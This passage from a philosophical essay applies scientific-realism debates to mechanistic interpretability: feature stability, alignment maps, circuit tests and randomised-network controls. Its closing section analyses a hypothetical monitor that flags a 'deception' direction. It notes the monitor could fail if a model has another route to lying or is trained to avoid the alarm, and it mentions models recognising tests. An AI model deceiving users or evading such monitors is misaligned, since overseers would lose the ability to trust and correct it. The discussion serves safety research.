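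About 52% of items reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable items often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. More training helped, but about 8% of items were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

The unstable items did not recur individually, but the subspaces they occupied did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost equally well on another. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders nearly always found the first eighty. They also reliably found the plane, but an item in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because there are many ways to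 divide up a plane.

A structural realist could believe in the plane and suspend judgement about the directions. In the simulation, this would avoid error but leave out twenty features that were really there. For GPT-2, the result is also less precise than "reproducible subspace" suggests. By one measure, the unstable items spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and subspaces that large will overlap a good deal anyway. The classifier result is better evidence that the unstable items' location is consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

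In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about individual features. They pair the items in two dictionaries one to one and average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK autoencoders trained on a language model's activations scored about 0.80, whereas earlier researchers sometimes found overlaps as low as 30% between standard autoencoders.

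They also explain when a dictionary should be unique. Let $A$ be the dictionary and let $f$ and $f'$ list the strengths of its items, with at most $k$ items active in each. The condition is that

$$Af = Af' \implies f = f',$$

so that no activation has two sparse descriptions. If this holds, the reconstruction is perfect and the data contain enough combinations of features, two dictionaries can differ only in the order and scaling of their items.

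The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of items and $k$ is the number active. With 16 items and 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 in a simulation of that size, and TopK autoencoders still matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ones. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 items with 64 active, for which the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. So the theorem helps explain why dictionaries can agree, but it doesn't guarantee anything about real ones.

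The two studies also disagree about which autoencoders are most consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that standard autoencoders were more stable, with 81% of items stable and 0.3% unstable in one setting, although these autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well. Stability therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that a dictionary matched the model's own features, since every run could make the same mistake.

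### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the most serious objection to structural realism in 1928, before the modern version of the view existed. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman pointed out, and Russell accepted, that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided there are enough of them. For example, the claim that some relation arranges four objects in a line is true of any four objects, because we can number them in any order and "has a lower number than" is such a relation. The claim therefore tells us only that there are four objects.

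Structural realists usually reply that they mean real or causal relations, not any way of pairing things up. This is reasonable, but it requires them to know which relations are real, which is more than knowing structure. Others keep the theory's observable claims fixed and treat only the rest as structure. But a theory understood this way is true whenever its observable claims are true and there are enough unobservable things, so believing its structure adds very little to believing its predictions.

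In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result about algorithms and networks. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers often use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm. Researchers swap the values of those coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into ordinary activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

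A small example shows what can go wrong. A hidden layer stores two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in separate units, and the network then outputs their XOR, written $x_1 \oplus x_2$. According to one algorithm, the layer holds $x_1$ for later use. Swapping the first unit between inputs confirms this. According to another algorithm, the layer already holds the finished answer, $v = x_1 \oplus x_2$. Now use the reversible map

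$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2).$$

Suppose the network is processing (0, 0), and the researcher swaps in the value of $v$ from (1, 0), which is 1. The new coordinates are (1, 0). Translating them back gives $x_1 = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the network outputs 1, as the second algorithm predicts. The second algorithm passes every other swap too. But the map computed the XOR, which the network had not yet done by this layer. If researchers had to match each variable to a single unit, the first algorithm would pass and the second would fail.

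Sutter and colleagues show that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Each possible output must be reachable from some activation in every layer. The network must have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables. Finally, the network must solve the task too.

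In experiments that went beyond the theorem, they used an algorithm for the indirect object task whose one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible maps, this algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly, although those models could not do the task. It also matched trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well. In a separate experiment with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the last layer than in earlier ones. Flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so where the network appeared to store its results depended on the choice of map.

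Sutter and colleagues' result closely parallels Newman's. He needed only enough objects, and they need little more than enough distinguishable activations. Their result is more surprising in one way, because an alignment has to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network, a test that doesn't apply to Newman's relations. But the theorem proves only that a map exists, and researchers may be unable to find it. One simple algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible maps were too small.

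Several limits on the maps might answer the objection:

- Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem. In the experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with its ability to do the task. But this limit assumes that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't.
- Testing on new examples is not enough. The perfect scores on random models already came from examples that the researchers had not used to fit the map, though they were of the same kind.
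- Fitting the same family of maps to an untrained network shows how much of the match comes from the maps. Researchers could then give an algorithm credit only for matching the trained network better.

A good test would combine these. Researchers would choose a family of maps beforehand, for reasons that don't depend on the algorithm, and check that it fails on untrained networks. They would then test the fitted map on unfamiliar kinds of input. A match would then be informative, but it would not be unique, since many explanations of a small XOR network pass even when each variable has to correspond to particular neurons. As with the reply to Newman, someone who accepts a limit on the maps also believes more than structure, because they believe something about how the network stores information.

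This objection applies less to the persistence results. The circuit comparisons did not use fitted maps. In a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the proportion of stable features collapsed, although an automatic method could still produce plausible labels for many of the features. Researchers therefore could not find this kind of stability in just any network.

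### The parts that produced the success

The remaining restriction is to believe only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its success. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher distinguished between the posits scientists use to derive predictions and those they merely presuppose. Fresnel derived his predictions using claims about how light waves behave, and on Kitcher's view the ether was an idle presupposition.

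Psillos gave a more exact criterion in *Scientific Realism*. A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction if scientists used it to derive the prediction, could not have derived the prediction from their other assumptions alone, and had no reasonable substitute for the hypothesis. For example, Laplace used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, to calculate the speed of sound in air. Psillos argued that the derivation needed only the claim that air heats up when it is compressed quickly, which is true whether or not heat is a fluid.

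Stanford objected that people can identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success only in hindsight. Maxwell and many of his contemporaries could not see how waves could exist without a medium, so they would have counted the ether among those parts. Modern philosophers call it idle because they know that physicists later abandoned it. Since they use present theories to pick out the parts responsible for an old theory's success, it is no surprise that those are the parts we still accept.

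Interpretability researchers seem able to avoid this problem, since they can remove part of an explanation and test the rest. In a study of fact editing, for example, Hase and colleagues in effect dropped the claim about where the model stores a fact by editing other layers, and the edits still worked. They had no better theory to replace the claim, but they still showed that it was idle.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide a more systematic case. They classified dictionary items as stable or unstable by comparing dictionaries, without looking at what each item contributed. Then they removed random sets of stable or unstable items, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing stable items damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which hardly affected either. So stability across runs, which researchers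 can measure immediately, is a fairly good guide to which items matter.

Redundancy makes removal tests less reliable. Under a simple removal test, the Name Movers would have seemed idle, because the Backup heads compensate for their loss. Psillos's condition about substitutes has the same problem. In the network with two redundant pathways, each pathway can substitute for the other, so neither would get credit under his condition.

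Bayat Makou and colleagues found this in real circuits. The connections common to all five conditions kept between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Adding connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model but the smallest. The network depends on some of these extra connections, but different searches find different ones. Someone who believed only in the connections that always appear would leave out much of the mechanism.

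The contribution of the rarest connections is less clear. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that adding the connections specific to one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. But in every model, the improvement on the band itself equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, and elsewhere they attribute that gap to connections shared by most conditions. They may have added every connection outside the core. If so, the result shows that these connections are useful for all kinds of word, but not which of them produce the improvement.

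The verdict also depends on which connections researchers remove. Many circuit tests keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, the common core scored about 0.97 on such a test, but only 0.12 when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept just the selected connections. The unselected connections therefore look essential on the second test, even though the first makes them look unnecessary.

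Even a careful removal test shows only whether a network needs certain components, not whether an explanation describes them correctly. Chughtai and colleagues' permutation network clearly needed the activity they interpreted as the product of two matrices, but later researchers could not find the multiplication itself, so a removal test would have supported a description that did not hold up.

Compact proofs are better suited to selective realism, because researchers can remove a claim from a proof without changing the network. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, for instance, a researcher could drop the claim that attention depends mainly on a number's size, write the best proof possible from the other claims, and compare its guaranteed accuracy and length of calculation with those of the original proof. Because the guarantee covers every input, this also avoids the risk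 of dismissing a part that seems idle on the tested examples but matters on others. The comparison still depends on how good the proofs are, so a claim that seems indispensable may turn out to be unnecessary when someone finds a better proof.

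## Ruling out rivals, or using an explanation without believing it

Selective realists believe only part of an explanation, but they still need evidence for that part. A researcher who doubts that explanatory virtues are evidence could keep running experiments until only one explanation is left, or use an explanation without deciding whether it is true.

### Inference to the only explanation

The philosopher James Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, defends ruling out rivals. Scientists who want to explain something usually assume that an explanation of some relevant kind exists. They think of several candidates and look for evidence that undermines all but one. Woodward contrasts this inference to the only explanation with inference to the best explanation. On his view, the fact that a hypothesis would explain a result well is a reason to investigate it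 but not to believe it.

He compares explanation with prediction. Predicting schizophrenia from a few genes would be very useful, but this is no evidence that anyone can do it. The genetic influence comes from a very large number of genes with small individual effects. Similarly, a short algorithm would be the most illuminating explanation of how a language model adds numbers, but the model may use thousands of neurons that each contribute a little.

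Woodward also endorses the spirit of an argument by William Roche and Elliott Sober. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, $O$ an observation, and $X$ the proposition that $H$ would explain $O$ if both were true. Roche and Sober claim that

$$P(H \mid O, X) = P(H \mid O).$$

Once a researcher has fully taken account of a patching result, learning that her hypothesis would explain it should not make her more confident in the hypothesis. Lipton could accept this for a researcher who already knows how probable the hypothesis makes the result, because he thought explanatory quality was only a way to estimate that probability.

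Woodward thinks many famous examples of inference to the best explanation are really cases of elimination. Charles Darwin argued that a false theory is unlikely to explain so many facts as well as natural selection does. On Woodward's reading, Darwin rejected divine creation because functionless traits refute it, not because it explains less well. This reading is debatable, since a creator could have made functionless traits for unknown reasons. Darwin's evidence arguably left creation possible but a very poor explanation, as defenders of inference to the best explanation would say. J. J. Thomson's argument that cathode rays consist of charged particles fits Woodward's account better, because Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape" from the conclusion.

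Alexander Bird gave a stricter version in "Inference to the Only Explanation" (2007). It permits the inference only if the fact has an explanation, the explanation belongs to a limited set of hypotheses, and the evidence refutes all but one of them. Bird later argued that Semmelweis's work on childbed fever, Lipton's main example, fits this pattern. Semmelweis rejected overcrowding as the cause because the safer ward was more crowded. He changed the women's birthing position and the priest's route through the ward, but neither change reduced the deaths. When he had the medical students wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses, the deaths fell sharply.

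Semmelweis's list of possible causes did not include bacteria. He first concluded that matter from corpses caused childbed fever, and had to extend this to matter from living people after women caught it from a patient. By elimination, he correctly worked out how the students spread the disease, but not what they were spreading.

John Norton's "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003) explains why such inferences work in some subjects and not others. He argued that facts about the particular subject make an induction good, not a universal rule. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally share their melting point. The same inference about wax would be bad, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. In later work, Norton argued that when scientists seem to choose the best explanation, its rivals have usually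 either conflicted with the evidence or needed extra assumptions that no evidence supported.

Norton's view suits neural networks because researchers know some of the relevant facts for certain. In GPT-2, only attention heads move information between token positions. If the model's answer at the end of a sentence depends on a name at the beginning, some head must have carried information about that name. This rules out every mechanism in which MLPs carry that information between positions, including mechanisms nobody has thought of.

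### When the true explanation is on the list

Ruling out rival explanations doesn't assume that better explanations are more likely to be true. But like inference to the best explanation, it requires the true explanation to be among those considered, and researchers may not have thought of it. For some claims, access to every weight and unlimited interventions can remove this risk.

Rivals are easiest to rule out when a claim has a definite opposite. For example, ablating head 9.6 in GPT-2 with a specified replacement either changes the model's average score on a specified set of sentences or doesn't, and researchers can run the experiment to find out.

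Researchers can sometimes list every explanation of a certain kind, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits in a small XOR network. But 85 of those circuits passed their tests, so even with a complete list, the evidence must still rule out all but one explanation.

A proof can exclude alternatives without listing them. For example, Wu and colleagues proved that if a neuron in a permutation network has both of the properties they unified, its input weights can take only one form.

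Nobody has a complete list or a proof of this kind for the algorithm of a large language model. Even if we consider only which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads belong to a circuit, and ignore what each head does, there are $2^{144}$ possibilities. Testing a million per second would take about $7 \times 10^{29}$ years.

Access to the weights doesn't solve this problem. The weights contain the complete computation, so researchers already know the true explanation at that level of detail. But they want a shorter description in terms of names, numbers or intentions, and the weights don't come with a list of possible descriptions. With full access, elimination is therefore reliable for claims about which components affect an output, but much less reliable for claims about what the components represent or which algorithm they carry out.

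### Testing circuits against random ones

Researchers can still rule out particular rivals. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are deliberately demanding:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a given example. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the hypothesis under test is that $|P(\Delta > 0) - 1/2| < 0.1$.
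- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's score should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. To see what removing an unnecessary connection looks like, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and then remove connections from those paths. Every real connection should matter more than most of these.

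Two of the circuits came from programs compiled into a network, so their mechanisms were known. People had found the other four in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
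| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits' results are some evidence that the tests measure the right thing. But the equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between a circuit's score and the model's, so a circuit can fail it and still be a good approximation. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every example would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest would pass.

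Passing a test can also be weak evidence that a circuit is good. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not show that it falls short, which can happen because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass.

The failures of minimality are more informative. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, or about half from the circuit for years, hardly changed either circuit's faithfulness.

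Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the two from small transformers were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

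But the knockout results depended on which values replaced the original activations. When Shi and colleagues used activations from a similar sentence with the key words changed, knocking out the entire model did less damage in the two GPT-2 tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They conclude that knockout effects are not enough to judge a circuit.

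These comparisons show that the circuits are better than arbitrary parts of the model, but they don't rule out the most serious rivals, which are other circuits found by searching for ones that do the task. Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the indirect object task that share few connections, and both would probably outperform random circuits easily.

### Randomised networks as rivals

A result may also come from the method or the input rather than from anything the network learned. To check this, researchers can apply the same method to networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test. A researcher measures how well an explanation fits the trained network, for example by the accuracy of a probe, and calls the result $T_{\text{obs}}$. She repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and calculates

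$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 7 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, so she cannot reject a chance result at the usual 5% level. If none do, $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty is the smallest number of randomised networks that can give a value below 5%, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks. The first used probes to predict whether a film review was positive, based on the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised versions at any layer. Words like "terrible" reveal a review's sentiment, and a random network can preserve enough information about its input words for a probe to use. So these probes give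 no good reason to think that BERT had computed the sentiment. They don't rule it out either, and BERT's advantage over the randomised networks grew in later layers.

In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. The paper notes that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which was already present in the representations of individual words.

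The third experiment used probes to predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on place names. This time, the randomised networks kept the trained word representations, and only the later layers were random. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layer the difference between the two was highly significant. This is good evidence that the trained layers make location easier to read from the activations, but it does not show that the model uses this information.

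Each kind of randomisation rules out a different rival. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered, while randomising everything except the word representations tests whether the later layers added anything. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained model. They still have to think of a rival before they can build a network to test it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. Another language model described each sampled dictionary item from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict whether highlighted words in other examples activated the item.

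In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one. In the smallest, they scored noticeably better for the trained version. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise in place of each word's representation, so that the same word was represented differently each time it appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the measure does detect whether there is any pattern to describe.

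Their suggested explanation is that random networks pass on the structure of their input. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features of which only a few are active. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The same few features are active, but they now point in the directions given by $WD$, and a sparse autoencoder may be able to find them. Real layers are more complicated, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with non-linear steps also preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to make it sparser. They do not claim to know which effect explains the results for language models.

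They did find that items in later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while items from the randomised models mostly continued to respond to one or a few. A description like "the word *coffee*" could be correct in both cases. The high scores for random networks therefore show that a correct description may be about the text and tell us little about what the network has learned to do with it. They don't show that the descriptions are false.

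When a dictionary has thousands of items, some will match any given concept by luck. To account for this, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compared each item with a synthetic copy. The copy has the same correlations with the other items as the original, but no connection of its own with the label that researchers want to predict. An item counts as a discovery if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy for predicting the label. The method is designed to keep false discoveries to 10% on average. For sentiment, it selected 129 of the 512 most active items in one layer of Pythia-70M.

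Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. An item that detects dates should fail a test about sentiment, and a useful item can fail because the test is conservative. The 10% guarantee also depends on modeling the activations as a bell curve, although an autoencoder's activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

### Assumptions that exclude rivals

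Researchers often rule out rival explanations by assumption. For example, someone who interprets an autoencoder latent as a single concept may assume that it can't be broken down further. Leask and colleagues later found that many latents could be broken down.

None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. One reader coded the papers, which covered circuits, autoencoders, probes and related methods. Two papers made an explicit causal claim in the abstract without saying what would justify it, and eight implied one. Three examined how sensitive their conclusions were, and none included a test that Lin and Liu counted as able to falsify the claim.

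The audit also looked for papers that used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining what else the claim required. Five did this and three partly did. The two that distinguished the score from the claim were both mainly about how existing methods fail.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, none had a section on identification assumptions, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result. But it adds almost nothing to the first audit, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have found such a section.

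The abstracts are better evidence about how researchers use scores. Between 19 and 26 of them presented a score as support for a causal claim, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders, who agreed only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the stricter count, the problem appeared in all six abstracts on autoencoders but only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published examples of misleading patches have made researchers who use patching more careful. This is plausible, but seven papers are too few to show it.

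They propose that authors name each assumption, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it were false. This wouldn't rule out every rival, but readers would know which rivals the experiments had excluded and which the authors had set aside without testing.

### Accepting an explanation without believing it

Van Fraassen offered an alternative, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this view, science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true. Someone can accept a theory, use it and plan research around it while believing only that it is empirically adequate. For example, a physicist can use a theory about electrons without deciding whether electrons exist.

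Joshi and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders. A constructive empiricist can use dictionary items to predict and control a model without claiming that the items are the model's real concepts. They think this is liberating because researchers no longer have to settle what a concept is, but they add that researchers must be honest about what they have shown. When researchers say that a model has a "deception feature", they often imply that the feature is part of the model's own computation, although they have shown only that it predicts a label or changes the output.

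It is unclear where to draw the line between observable and unobservable in a network. Van Fraassen counted as observable only what people can perceive without instruments, which would include the text on a screen but not the activations. Yet a researcher can read any activation exactly, so doubting their values would be odd. A more natural line would separate activations and outputs from claims about what the activations represent. An explanation would then be adequate if it were right about every activation and output, on every input and under every intervention. This is a demanding standard. In the network with two redundant pathways, for example, the circuit $\{A\}$ predicts ordinary outputs perfectly but fails the standard because it is wrong about interventions. An explanation that met the standard would already contain much of the content of a mechanism claim.

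Woodward rejects van Fraassen's account of the aims of science. He thinks finding explanations is a goal in its own right, and that scientists often have to accept unobservable things to achieve it. People who want to know how a network works will probably agree with him, but those who mainly want to make networks safer may not need to.

Some leading interpretability researchers have moved towards the more practical goal. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today as stand-ins for the problems they care about. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, says that this approach could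 quickly produce tools such as probes that detect hidden goals.

This view is about which research to do, and one can hold it while believing many mechanism claims. But it suggests that researchers could evaluate a tool's performance instead of the explanation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises judging tools by a chosen downstream metric. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of DeepMind's proposal, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal.

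Joshi and colleagues make the more basic objection that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations on which the tool would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and autoencoder-based probes that fail on new kinds of data. On this view, a pragmatist still has to rule out rival explanations.

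### A monitor built on a feature

Safety monitoring is a good test of whether people can rely on a feature without believing anything about the mechanism. Suppose a developer finds a direction that is active when a model deceives users, and builds a monitor that raises an alarm whenever that direction is active. To test the monitor, she instructs the model to lie in various conversations, and the monitor catches 95% of the lies.

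The direction might represent a conflict between what the model is saying and other information it has, or it might represent the topic of lying, which her instructions always mention. Both hypotheses predict the test result. But in actual use, the model might falsely report that it has finished a task when nobody has mentioned lying. The monitor might still catch 95% of such cases if the first hypothesis is true, but only 20% if the second is.

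If the developer gives the hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, she should expect the monitor to catch 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20%, or 65%. To rely on the original 95%, she has to assume that the first hypothesis is true, or at least that the direction will behave as if it were.

Constructive empiricism does not remove this risk. Empirical adequacy covers all observable events, including future ones, so accepting the monitor as adequate means believing it will work in untested cases. A constructive empiricist can avoid being wrong about what the direction represents, but the developer mainly worries that the monitor will miss the next lie.

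However, the developer doesn't need to believe a full account of how the model deceives people. Scientists who thought heat was a fluid could still make good thermometers, because mercury expands when warmed, whatever heat is. They only needed the expansion to be regular across the temperatures they measured. Likewise, the developer needs the direction to stay connected with deception in new situations. Relying on that connection still means assuming something about the network's internal causes, since the connection could break if the model has a second way of producing deceptive answers, or if training rewards the model for avoiding the alarm.

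She could try to avoid even this claim by collecting statistics from actual use. If the monitor catches all of 300 randomly chosen deceptive answers, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of answers of that kind. This method works well for a spam filter because people can check which messages were spam. For deception, she would need another reliable way to identify the deceptive answers, which would make the monitor less necessary. The statistics also provide little evidence about situations absent from the sample, such as a model's first opportunity to do serious harm.

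Pragmatism works better when people can check what a tool finds. If a feature leads an investigator to a suspicious conversation, she can read the conversation and judge it herself, so a wrong label only wastes her time. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives a less clear-cut example, in which researchers used steering to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. They can observe how the steered model behaves, but to infer that the ordinary model would behave the same way when it doesn't recognise a test, they have to assume that steering removed the recognition and did little else.

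The developer can test the monitor on cases where her two hypotheses predict different results. She could use false reports that never mention lying, along with honest summaries of novels about liars. If the monitor flags the false reports but not the summaries, she can largely rule out the second hypothesis without appealing to simplicity or any other virtue. She might still have missed a third hypothesis, for example that the direction responds to the kinds of mistake she chose for her false reports.
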